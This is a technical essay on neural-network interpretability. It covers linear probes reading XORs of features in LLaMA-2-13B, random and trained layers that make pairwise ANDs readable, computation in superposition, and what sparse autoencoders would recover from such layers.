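Marks found this hard to believe and set out to disprove it. One objection was that probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a feature from a network's activations, often work reasonably well on new kinds of data, and readable XORs should make that harder. Suppose we train a probe for *a* on examples where *b* is always absent. On these examples *a* and *a* ⊕ *b* are identical, so the probe should learn a mixture of their directions. When *b* is present the two are opposites, so if both directions are equally strong, the probe's accuracy should fall to 50%. Marks also pointed out that if XORs of XORs were represented too, *N* features would turn into about $2^N$.

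The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, with 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their 1,500 negations. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest, giving each negation the same name as its statement. Marks then trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the final full stop after layer 14 to predict whether the text began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", whether it was true, and the XORs of these features. The probes were trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest.

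XOR is a good test of whether a probe has access to an interaction between *a* and *b*. A linear probe can classify AND from *a* and *b* alone, but for XOR it gets at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75% accuracy if the combinations are equally common. In every case that Marks examined, the XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect.

Some of these XORs are less surprising than others. The XOR of "contains *not*" and "is true" has a natural meaning, since it is 1 exactly when the statement without its "not" would be true. A model that evaluates a negated sentence might well compute this first. The XOR that Marks stressed, of "begins with *Alice*" and "contains *not*", has no such meaning. Overlap between the training and test sets also cannot easily explain why it is readable. A statement and its negation share a name but have opposite values of this XOR, so a probe that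 memorised cities from the training set would do worse on the test set.

Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the non-negated statements. This made "contains *not*" impossible to read linearly, but its XORs with the other two features remained readable. The result also held when the names came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

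The most informative control was a copy of the model with the entries shuffled within each weight matrix. The name and the "not" were still readable from this scrambled copy, but their XOR could be read no more accurately than the 75% baseline, so training seems to matter for making the XOR readable.

Others had less success. One researcher combined the names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different, unpublished model, and got more than 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. The researcher called this result preliminary. Another test, in the much smaller open model Pythia-70M, found an XOR above the baseline only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. Marks's result is strong for the model and features tested, but it doesn't establish that language models represent the XOR of every pair of features.

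### A random layer makes every AND readable

An AND can become readable without any training. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and its biases are zero, about 1/ε² neurons (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to make every pairwise AND readable to within an error of ε, except with negligible probability.

Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input *j* to neuron *i*, with variance 1. Neuron *i* outputs the ReLU of the sum of its weights from the active inputs. To read the AND of inputs *k* and *l*, we give each of the *d* neurons the readout weight

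$$r_i = \frac{1}{E\,d}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{ik})\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{il}),$$

where *E* is a constant that sets the scale. The readout adds the neurons for which the two weights have the same sign and subtracts those for which they differ.

If input *l* is inactive, the neuron's output does not depend on $w_{il}$. That weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the contributions cancel on average and the expected reading is 0. The same is true if *k* is inactive, or if both are.

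When both inputs are active, their weights into a neuron reinforce each other if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they have opposite signs. The total input is therefore more spread out across neurons with matching signs. It is symmetric around zero in both groups, and the average ReLU of a symmetric quantity grows with its spread. With three active inputs, the average output is about 0.86 for neurons with matching signs and 0.52 for the others. *E* is half the difference, about 0.17, which makes the expected reading exactly 1.

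The reading is an average over *d* independent neurons, so its deviation from the expected value shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. Large deviations are rare enough that the bound, loosened by a logarithmic factor, holds for all pairs and all inputs at once. With three active inputs, the standard deviation is about $7.3/\sqrt d$. At 1,000 neurons, the width in Newgas's standard setting, that is 0.23, hardly better than the worst-case error of 1/4 from the raw inputs. At 100,000 neurons, it is 0.023.

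As with superposed inputs, the full proof assumes that the same number of inputs is active each time, and the sign readout depends on this. If we set *E* for three active inputs and then activate only *k* and *l*, the expected reading is 1.39 instead of 1, and adding neurons doesn't correct this. A different readout can correct it without changing the layer. Some fixed function of $w_{ik}$ and $w_{il}$ gives an expected reading of 1 whenever both *k* and *l* are active and 0 otherwise, for any number of active inputs up to a chosen limit, though it may be noisier than the sign readout. Such a function exists because the neurons' average output is a different function of the two weights for each possible number of active inputs, and these functions remain linearly independent even after we remove everything that depends on one weight alone.

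The inputs are readable from the same layer, with readout weights $2w_{ik}/d$. The expected reading is exactly the value of input *k*, however many others are active. With three active inputs and 1,000 neurons, its standard deviation is below 0.1. A single active input makes about half of this layer's neurons fire, whereas it makes none fire in the sparse layer. By the identity, every pairwise XOR is therefore readable from this layer too.

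Experiments are consistent with the theorem. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes networks trained on the Universal-AND task, and a variant that kept random first-layer weights and trained only the readout. The variant's loss was worse by only a constant factor. Training the first layer therefore helped, but random weights already provided most of what the task required.

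### Useful computation or a by-product?

A model might compute Marks's XORs because they help it predict text, or the XORs might be by-products of other computations. Shah expected both explanations to be true to some extent, and pointed out that an XOR with "contains *not*" could plausibly help a model handle negation. Marks replied that the XOR of "true" and "banana" was just as readable, though it had no obvious use.

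A model might benefit from computing many combinations in its early layers, before it is settled which ones later layers will need, even if most go unused. If so, the unused XORs should become less readable when training penalises dense activations, or when a smaller model is trained to imitate the original. Removing them should also make the model worse at learning new tasks from examples in its prompt. Proponents of this idea suggested these tests but did not report any results.

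Marks leaned towards one version of the by-product explanation. A model may compute many useful features that are each slightly correlated with *a* ∧ *b*, beyond their correlations with *a* and *b* separately, and a probe could combine them into a good estimate. Marks had doubts about this too, because near-perfect accuracy would require either very many such features or a few very clean ones.

A simpler version is that the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. Suppose an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, contributes to both *a* and *b*. Its attention weights have to sum to one, so it may contribute less to *a* when it is also carrying information about *b*. Similarly, an MLP neuron that serves both features responds nonlinearly to their sum. Either effect makes δ nonzero, even if the model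 has no use for the XOR. This seems to me the simplest explanation, because superposition already leads us to expect shared heads and neurons.

At first sight the scrambled model contradicts it, since scrambled weights are also random and their XORs were not readable. But the theorem concerns one wide layer with few active inputs, and its readout becomes noisy as more inputs are active. If we use the product $w_{ik}w_{il}$ in place of the signs, which Hänni and colleagues say also works, the typical error for *s* active inputs is about

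$$s\sqrt{\pi/d}.$$

They state a smaller error, of order $\sqrt{s/d}$, but their proof seems to omit a factor of $\sqrt s$ when it rescales the readout. The theorem for fixed *s* is unaffected. The error is below 1 only if *s* is well below $\sqrt d$, so a random layer can fail to make XORs readable when many features vary at once. The scrambled model had to represent names, cities and countries together, and its scrambled attention may have carried only weak information about them to the final full stop. There were also fewer training examples (2,400) than activation dimensions (5,120), which makes a weak interaction hard to find even if a good readout exists.

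An experiment in reply to Marks fits this account. It passed vectors of random +1s and −1s through ten random MLP layers, each of which added its output to its input. The XOR of two coordinates was not readable when all the coordinates were independent, but it was when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one. With independent coordinates, *s* equals the number of dimensions, so for a layer of similar width the formula predicts an error far above 1. Copying leaves fewer independent features for the same number of neurons, which lowers the predicted error.

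The random layer also suggests why XORs of many features need not become a problem. The typical errors below are calculated for 1,000 neurons and readouts based on products of weights, when none of the inputs being read is active.

| What the readout gives | 3 active inputs | 10 active inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| AND of two inputs | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| AND of three inputs | 0.41 | 4.6 |

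An XOR of three features contains the AND of all three, so it inherits the largest of these errors. Shah had guessed that by-product XORs would weaken in this way as they involved more features. Forster's theorem about matrices of signs also implies a hard limit. If all $2^N$ combinations of *N* features can occur, making every XOR of the features linearly separable takes at least $2^{N/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so it could do this for at most 24 features.

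### Why probes can still generalise

Marks's argument that probes should fail assumed that an input and its XOR with another feature are equally strong. Suppose instead that *a*, *b* and *a* ⊕ *b* have directions at right angles, with lengths 1, 1 and κ. A probe trained on examples without *b*, where only *a* and the XOR vary, learns the difference between the average activations with and without *a*. Without noise, each example's dot product with that difference is $(1+\kappa^2)/2$ from the decision threshold. When *b* is present, the XOR is true exactly when *a* is false, so the distance falls to $(1-\kappa^2)/2$.

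For κ = 1 the distance falls to zero, which gives the 50% accuracy that Marks predicted. For κ = 1/2 it falls from 0.625 to 0.375, and the probe still classifies every example correctly. Noise would cause some errors, but a weak XOR lowers the probe's confidence well before it reverses the classification.

In Marks's data, the XOR seems to be the weaker component. "Contains *not*" lay along the direction of greatest variation in the activations and the name along the direction of third-greatest variation, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction onward. A probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked on the "Bob" statements, though one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to negated ones. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reaches a similar conclusion from its trained network. Reading the XOR in that network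 requires larger weights than reading the input, so the usual penalty on large weights favours a probe for the input.

### From readable to used

In a random layer, a probe can read every AND even though nothing uses any of them, so a successful probe is evidence only that a function is available. Hänni and colleagues extend this caution to directions that explain as much as 80% of the variance and to the features that SAEs find. The caution seems warranted for SAEs because they can find interpretable latents even in transformers with random weights.

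A trained layer may also contain many ANDs that the network never uses. Suppose one part of a network needs ANDs of features describing a text's language, and an unrelated part needs ANDs of features describing its subject. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* argues that both parts might share all the neurons of one layer, because a readout averages away more noise when it draws on more neurons. ANDs that combine a language with a subject would then be readable too, even if the network never used them. The paper didn't measure this, since its training task required the AND of every pair.

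The scrambled model rules out one trivial explanation for a probe's success, that any network of the same design would do as well. It cannot show that the trained network uses what the probe reads, because training can also produce readable features that the network doesn't use. To test for use, we have to change the activation and measure the effect later in the network.

One way is to remove the interaction and leave the inputs alone. When *a* and *b* are both present, we replace the activation $h_{11}$ by

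$$h_{10} + h_{01} - h_{00},$$

where the three terms come from inputs that differ only in *a* and *b*. The replacement is what the layer would have produced if the two features had simply added up. If a linear readout *R* follows, its output changes by exactly −*R*δ, with δ computed for that input. In a small network we can calculate this for every pair and so find out which ANDs the readout uses. In a language model we would need closely matched texts, and we would compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, since any unusual activation can disturb later layers.

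If the output stays the same, the test shows only that this layer's version of the conjunction is unnecessary, because later layers may still compute it from *a* and *b*. The test should remove the whole interaction, because a network that corrects small errors would also cancel a small change along a direction it uses. Hänni and colleagues describe follow-up work on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to an activation hardly affected the output, and they regard this as weak evidence of error correction.

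## Which circuits does training find?

A proof that suitable weights exist gives no reason to expect that gradient descent will find them. The weights it does find can affect what dictionary learning recovers, because dictionaries are trained on activations, and two layers can have very different activations even when the same ANDs are readable from both.

### Two weights per neuron

Newgas trained the layer and its readout together, on random inputs with exactly three of the 100 features active. Only three of the 4,950 ANDs are true on such an input, so a network that always output 0 would have a mean squared error of 0.0006. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally. Training also included weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero.

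Unlike in the sparse random construction, every neuron in the trained networks had a nonzero weight on every input. Each neuron's weights clustered around two values, one positive and one negative, with no visible pattern in which inputs got the positive one. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, so each neuron's weights averaged nearly zero.

For any two inputs, this sorts the neurons into four classes. The table gives each class's share of the neurons and its output for each state of the two inputs. It uses a bias of 0.05, which Newgas chose for illustration, and leaves out the third active input for now.

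| Class | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Share | Neither active | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the fraction of positive weights, the shares are $p^2$, $p(1-p)$ twice, and $(1-p)^2$. (The paper prints $p(1-p)$ for class C as well, but the shares would then not add up to 1.) Writing each letter for the average output of its class, the combination

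$$4\,(A + C - B_1 - B_2)$$

is 1 when both inputs are active and 0 in the other three cases. The trained readout had this pattern of signs. Its weights were largest on the neurons of class C, because the smallest class has to contribute as much in total as the others.

With these constants, a neuron whose three active inputs all have the positive weight receives 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. Each negative weight in place of a positive one lowers the total by 0.35, so the neuron outputs 0.35 if none of its roughly 25 inputs with negative weights is active, and 0 otherwise.

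Neurons with a positive weight on x₁ and neurons with a negative one have the same average output when x₁ is inactive, but when x₁ is active, the negative group outputs 0. The difference between the two averages therefore indicates whether x₁ is active. Taking the same kind of difference for x₂ as well indicates the product x₁x₂, which is the AND. This double difference is $(A - B_2) - (B_1 - C)$, the same combination as before. Its average is 0.26 when both inputs are active, because the third input turns off a quarter of class A, and 0 otherwise. The readout therefore needs a factor of 3.8 instead of 4.

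### Why the dense circuit has smaller errors

These averages are exact only for infinitely many neurons. In a finite layer, the other active inputs silence a slightly different share of each class, and the differences do not cancel completely. For 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, we can calculate the typical error of this readout and compare it with that of the sparse construction at *p* = 0.1, after subtracting 0.1 from each sparse reading. Both columns assume that every class or shared set has its average size.

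| Active inputs in the pair | Dense circuit | Sparse construction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| One | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.11 | 0.09 |

If the three kinds of pair are weighted equally, as in Newgas's loss, the root-mean-square error is about 0.07 for the dense circuit and 0.12 for the sparse one. The dense circuit averages over all 1,000 neurons, while the sparse one averages over about ten. The dense circuit does worse only on pairs with no active input, where its readout depends on the roughly 60 neurons in class C and most of the sparse circuit's neurons are inactive.

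Some errors are large even when the average error is small. Each input has 4,656 pairs in which neither member is active, and if their errors are roughly normally distributed, about thirty will exceed 0.3. However, a trained readout can improve on plain class averages.

Newgas compares the two circuits with a more general argument about large layers. In the sparse construction, the variance of a reading is of order

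$$\frac{s}{dp} = \frac{s}{\sqrt d\,\log^2 m},$$

since each neuron's interference has a variance of about *sp* and the readout averages over $dp^2$ neurons. The dense circuit averages over a fixed fraction of all *d* neurons, but its readout weights have to grow as more inputs become active. A ReLU is linear on either side of its threshold, so a neuron helps to distinguish an AND from a sum only if the other active inputs have brought it close to that threshold. As *s* grows, the neurons' total inputs spread out, and the fraction close to the threshold falls as $1/\sqrt s$. The weights must grow as $\sqrt s$ to compensate, which gives a variance of order $s^2/d$.

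By this estimate, the dense circuit is better when *s* is small compared with $\sqrt d/\log^2 m$. Newgas acknowledges that the argument rests on approximations without rigorous proof. The estimate is also weak evidence about the experiment, where three inputs were active but $\sqrt d/\log^2 m$ is only about 1.5 (with 1,000 neurons, 100 inputs and natural logarithms). The direct calculation above is better evidence that the dense circuit has the lower loss at this size.

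Weight decay also favors dense circuits. Because it penalizes squared weights, spreading a computation over many small weights incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it in a few large ones. The trained networks did not dedicate a neuron to each AND, even when the layer had enough neurons to do so. Newgas doubts that such a clean two-valued pattern would appear outside toy models, since it lowers the loss by only a constant factor compared with random weights. The density of the weights seems to be the more general finding.

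### Too many active inputs

From about ten active inputs, and especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions. In some, the first-layer weights hardly moved from their random starting values, and the readout did all the work. In others, the output was roughly

$$0.4\,(x_i + x_j),$$

which contains no conjunction at all. If the three kinds of pair count equally, 0.4 is the multiple of $x_i + x_j$ with the smallest squared error, and its root-mean-square error is 0.26.

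The dense circuit can do worse than that. With the constants from the table and ten active inputs, its error is about 0.4 with 1,000 neurons and more than 1 with 100. This is a rough guide, since training could find better constants for ten inputs, but it suggests why adding the inputs becomes competitive. With 50 of 100 inputs active and 100 neurons, Newgas found another pattern, with no class C and more evenly distributed weights.

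### Codes for individual conjunctions

Universal-AND requires computing the AND of every pair of inputs. When a task needs only certain conjunctions, training can produce a circuit that computes each one with its own set of neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks with one hidden layer and a single output to evaluate formulas such as "(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or ...". They wanted to know whether training would produce anything like the output channels in Adler and Shavit's construction, where a random set of neurons computes each AND.

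The first example network had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. Each training example had between two and six true inputs. After training, some neurons raised the output and others lowered it, depending on the sign of their output weights, and these two groups had different input weights.

Among the neurons that raise the output, the two inputs of an AND have almost identical weights. For example, inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights into the same six neurons. These neurons have negative biases, so each computes a soft version of the AND, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_{11} - b)$, with the weights and bias adjusted by training. Adler and colleagues call this set of neurons the feature's code, and the whole scheme feature channel coding. Codes overlap, and one of the six neurons responds to four different ANDs. If x₃ is true together with x₄, which belongs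 to another AND, two neurons respond instead of six.

The neurons that lower the output correct for such overlaps. The two inputs of an AND tend to have weights of opposite sign in these neurons, so they cancel when both are true. If only one is true, or if two inputs from different ANDs are true, some of these neurons fire and push the output down. For a single pair of inputs, this is close to an XOR.

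The pattern is regular enough to reveal the formula. Without using activations or a second network, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. This recovered nearly every pair, provided the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

Each of the eight ANDs in this example could have had two neurons of its own, but training still produced overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues hypothesize, but have not proved, that gradient descent is more likely to reach an overlapping arrangement because there are many more of these than non-overlapping ones.

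### How many codes fit

Adler and colleagues moved to ANDs of four inputs to see where the scheme stops working. They used 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and increased the number of ANDs from 2 to 64, with ten random formulas at each setting. For each AND, they counted the coding neurons, which raise the output and have positive weights on all four inputs. With few ANDs, coding neurons were much more common than in random matrices with a similar balance of signs. For example, with 64 neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 coding neurons.

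The count falls as the formula grows, for a simple reason. About half of the neurons raise the output, and about half of their input weights are positive. A layer with *d* neurons and *m* inputs therefore has about *dm*/4 positive weights available for codes. Each coding neuron uses four of them, so with *k* ANDs there is room for about

$$\frac{dm}{16k}$$

coding neurons per AND, if we ignore overlaps. With 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 ANDs this gives 2, which is almost exactly what Adler and colleagues measured. In all three sizes of network, errors began to accumulate once the count fell below about 1.5 to 2, and they found no sign of an alternative method that took over.

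This point came when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, so Adler and colleagues say these networks do not really compute in superposition. But the two numbers seem to match because the experiments used 32 inputs. Setting the formula equal to 2 gives *k* = *dm*/32, which is *d* when *m* is 32. With 64 inputs, the formula would predict room for twice as many ANDs as neurons, but the experiments did not vary the number of inputs. Adler and colleagues also report that networks handled many more ANDs when each involved only two inputs, because the codes could then overlap more.

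These networks also differ from Universal-AND in that they output a single yes or no. The layer therefore needs to make only the OR of its ANDs available, and training does not require a readout to distinguish one true AND from another. The codes happen to preserve much of that information, but a more efficient circuit for the same formula might not.

### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

The clearest dispute over whether training finds computation in superposition concerns a simpler task with no conjunctions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Each input was usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. They built the network to test parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components.

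An obvious solution is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored function has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and appeared to treat all its inputs alike, which suggested that it was computing more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. Braun and colleagues had represented each input by a random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions and read the outputs along the same vectors. As in a transformer, the network added the layer's output to its input, and the target was accordingly $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Since random vectors are not exactly at right angles, reading the input back gives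 $x - Mx$ instead of *x*, where the matrix *M* holds the overlaps. The layer has to make up the difference, so what it actually has to learn is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

The overlaps are small, typically about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. But *Mx* is a linear function that mixes different inputs, and a layer can lower its loss by approximating *Mx* without computing any additional ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a plain layer directly on the combined target. The layer reproduced the original results, and it still did when they replaced *M* with a random matrix of similar size. Setting *M* to zero removed the advantage for sparse inputs. The advantage grew with the size of *M* up to entries of about 0.03. When Bhagat and colleagues continued training a network without the mixing it had first been trained with, the loss went straight back to that of the obvious solution.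 This is evidence against Braun and colleagues' suspicion that the mixing only helped training.

The learned weights also fit this explanation. The directions the neurons read and write lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space where *M* has positive eigenvalues. A network constructed by factoring *M* alone also beat the 0.083 baseline, but by less than the trained one did, so Bhagat and colleagues have not fully explained the trained weights. Shi and colleagues also point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The conclusion about the advantage still seems safe to me, because the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed, both in training from scratch and in further training.

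### Changing the loss

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removes the mixing and changes the loss. The network again has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, with two inputs active on average. When trained with the usual squared error, it learned half of the functions almost perfectly and ignored the other half. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of this paper and both earlier ones, so the dispute is largely one of researchers correcting their own result.

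The exponent could matter because powers above 2 penalise a few large errors more than many moderate ones with the same total squared error. Suppose 50 functions each have an error of *e* and the other 50 have none. Spreading the same total squared error over all 100 would give each an error of $e/\sqrt2$. The sum of squares would stay at $50e^2$, but the sum of fourth powers would fall from $50e^4$ to $25e^4$. All the exponents tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to evenly spread errors.

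The resulting circuit is sparse. Each input has a weight of about 0.34 on five to seven of the 50 neurons and about −0.02 on the others. Each neuron has the larger weight for ten to twelve inputs. A positive input activates its five to seven neurons, while a negative input leaves them inactive and barely activates the rest, so the layer reproduces the ReLU.

An intervention confirmed that which neurons are active identifies the input. The experimenters placed the activation values from one input on the neurons of another input's code. For every pair of inputs with codes of equal length, the largest output was then the one for the second input. The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the standard linear way to undo them. Replacing the readout with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

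The paper then replaced the trained weights with the list of codes plus three numbers: a weight for neurons in a code, a weight for the other neurons, and a scale for the readout.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codes, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codes, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codes, overlaps not reduced | 1.90 |
| Half of the functions exact, constant outputs for the rest | about 26 |
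| Half of the functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

In the best designed codes, every input uses five neurons, every neuron is used by the same number of inputs, and pairs of inputs share few neurons. These codes do as well as the trained ones, so which specific codes training finds hardly matters. The trained network still does better than any of these descriptions, because its weights vary within a code in ways the paper only partly explains. Its outputs are also systematically too small, about 0.81 times the correct value for a positive input. This shrinkage reduces interference in the many outputs that should be 0.

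Borobia and colleagues found the same effect of the loss in a larger set of 400 networks, most with twice as many features as neurons. For layers of 50 to 400 neurons, the code's average squared interference under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum after training on squared error, and less than 1.001 times the minimum after training on the fourth power of the error. But an untrained random code was already within 2% of the minimum, so being close to it is not evidence that training has found an especially good code.

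A more demanding measure does separate trained from random codes. For each feature, Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active at once before a linear threshold can no longer reliably detect that feature. For the worst feature in a layer of 50 neurons, the limit was about 4.5 with the fourth-power code and 3.2 with the random one. At 400 neurons, the limits were 10.5 and 8.9, so the trained code's advantage shrank from 42% to 18%.

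Training can also find a sparse code without the fourth-power loss. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a one-layer network that receives a weighted sum of vectors for a few words and has to assign equal probability to exactly those words. Its loss is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training gave each word a sparse, apparently random set of neurons. The hidden layer seems to compute which neurons belong to at least one of the given words, and a word receives the highest output if all of its own neurons are among them. A Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set in computer memory, works on the same principle. It never misses a member but occasionally accepts a non-member whose positions in memory have all been marked by members, and the trained network made the same kind of mistake. The paper's account of the weights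 is incomplete and does not explain how the network makes the probabilities so nearly equal.

These sparse codes resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction, but neither of the tasks that produced them involves making pairwise ANDs readable. Training on that task produced dense weights. The experiments also differ in the loss, the number of neurons per input and the use of weight decay, so we cannot tell which difference determines whether the weights are sparse or dense. An obvious next experiment would be to train on Universal-AND with a fourth-power loss.

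### What the activations contain

One active input leaves every neuron silent in the sparse construction but changes the output of every neuron in Newgas's dense circuit. For a dictionary, this is the important difference between the two. The table compares two layers of 1,000 neurons, using *p* = 0.1 for the sparse one and Newgas's illustrative constants for the dense one.

| Active inputs | Sparse layer | Dense layer |
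|---|---|---|
| 0 | All silent | All neurons at 0.05 |
| 1 | All silent | About 750 neurons at 0.15 |
| 2 | About 10 neurons at 1 | About 560 neurons at 0.25 |
| 3 | About 28 neurons, nearly all at 1 | About 420 neurons at 0.35 |

The dense layer therefore carries the inputs along with their ANDs. With the classes defined as above, and ignoring other active inputs, the readout

$$4A - 4B_2 + \tfrac83 B_1 - \tfrac83 C$$

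gives x₁ itself. (Newgas prints it with B₁ and B₂ exchanged, which gives x₂.)

Over all inputs with exactly three active features, the best linear function of the features accounts for about 73% of a dense neuron's variance and about 30% of a sparse neuron's. The rest comes from combinations of features. A linear function can explain some of the sparse neuron's variance because the ANDs are correlated with the individual features, since each active feature belongs to two of the three true ANDs.

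In the networks that Adler and colleagues trained, the neurons that raise the output have negative biases and respond mainly to pairs of inputs. Many of the neurons that lower the output respond to one input when its partner is missing.

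## What should a sparse autoencoder find in such a layer?

We can work out from the definitions which atoms would give an SAE a low training loss on the two layers just compared, the sparse random construction and the dense circuit that Newgas trained. No published theorem covers these layers directly, so the figures below are our own calculations unless a source is named. They assume 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and sets of neurons of average size. They describe the best available solutions, which training may not reach.

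### The sparse layer

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, every neuron outputs zero when only one input is active. The autoencoder then has nothing to reconstruct, and any latent that fired could only add error.

When *a* and *b* are both active, the ten or so neurons that read both output 1 and the others output 0. This activation, $P_{ab}$, is the pair atom of *a* and *b*, and a single latent with this atom (scaled to unit length) reproduces it exactly. A dictionary with one latent per input fits the same data poorly. Even if exactly two inputs are active on every example, so that no atom has to represent an input on its own, the best 100 input atoms leave more than 80% of the variance unexplained.

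With three active inputs, pair atoms need a correction. A neuron that reads all three outputs 2, but it belongs to three pair atoms, which add up to 3. The activation is therefore

$$h = P_{ab} + P_{ac} + P_{bc} - T_{abc},$$

where $T_{abc}$ is 1 on the neurons that read all three inputs and 0 elsewhere. Only about one of the 28 firing neurons does so, and a dictionary that ignores the correction misses about 3% of the activation's squared length. For a neuron with *c* ≥ 1 active inputs, the general rule is

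$$c - 1 = \binom{c}{2} - \binom{c}{3} + \binom{c}{4} - \dots,$$

so larger conjunctions enter with alternating signs. They matter little as long as few neurons read three or more of the active inputs.

### The dense layer

The dense circuit responds to single inputs, so the SAE is more likely to find input atoms there. With Newgas's illustrative constants, every neuron's activation is 0.05 when no input is active, and the SAE's constant term β can supply this baseline. The table shows how much the activation of each class of neurons changes from the baseline when no inputs other than x₁ and x₂ are active.

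| Class | Share | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Sum of the two | Both active | Missing from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B₁ | 19% | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| B₂ | 19% | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| C | 6% | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding the two single-input responses gives exactly the right result only in the largest class. Averaged over neurons, the squared error is 0.0039 and the squared change from rest is 0.0236, so the sum leaves 16.6% of the squared change unexplained. The last column is the interaction δ defined earlier, the part of the activation that depends on the two inputs jointly.

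A pair atom reproduces the whole change exactly, and its L1 penalty is smaller than that of several atoms that add up to the same change. Atoms have unit length, so a latent's activity equals the length of the vector it contributes, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths.

| Dictionary | Latents in it | Active for one pair | Unexplained | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
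| Inputs | 100 | 2 | 17% | 5.7 |
| Pairs | 4,950 | 1 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Inputs and interactions | 5,050 | 3 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Copies of the neurons | 1,000 | about 560 | 0 | 141 |

An interpreter would probably want the dictionary in the third row, which has a latent for each input plus one for what the layer adds when both are present. It is exact, but its total activity is 58% higher than that of the pair dictionary, and it uses three latents where the pair dictionary uses one. When the number of latents isn't a constraint, the L1 objective therefore favors combining two inputs and their conjunction in one latent over separating them.

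The pair dictionary's disadvantage is its size. A hundred latents explain five sixths of the squared change, and explaining the remaining sixth takes almost fifty times as many.

When exactly two inputs are active on every example, the two layers turn out to differ in only one number. In both, the neurons with positive weights on both inputs share one value and all the others output 0. If *p* is the fraction of positive weights, the best input atoms, now fitted to the pairs themselves, leave a fraction

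$$\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

of the variance unexplained when there are many inputs. This is 82% for the sparse layer (*p* = 0.1) and 14% for the dense one (*p* = 0.75). The same ANDs are readable from both layers, but a dictionary has a strong reason to represent them only in the first.

### More active inputs

With *s* active inputs, $s(s-1)/2$ pairs are active. At *s* = 2, a pair dictionary whose latents fire for every true conjunction therefore uses one latent, while an input dictionary uses two. Both use three at *s* = 3, and the pair dictionary uses more for larger *s*. The last two columns below show how much of the variance the best 100 input atoms leave unexplained when every example has exactly *s* active inputs.

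| Active inputs | Active pairs | Unexplained by inputs, sparse layer | Unexplained by inputs, dense layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 83% | 14% |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 27% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 18% |
| 10 | 45 | 23% | 20% |

At *s* = 3, the best pair atoms leave only 2% to 3% of the variance unexplained in either layer. Pairs still reconstruct better than inputs, but they are no longer sparser, since both use the same number of active latents. At *s* = 10, describing the sparse layer by its true conjunctions takes 45 active latents, while ten input latents explain more than three quarters of the variance. By then a typical neuron receives one active input and many receive several, and a ReLU above its threshold adds up the inputs it receives.

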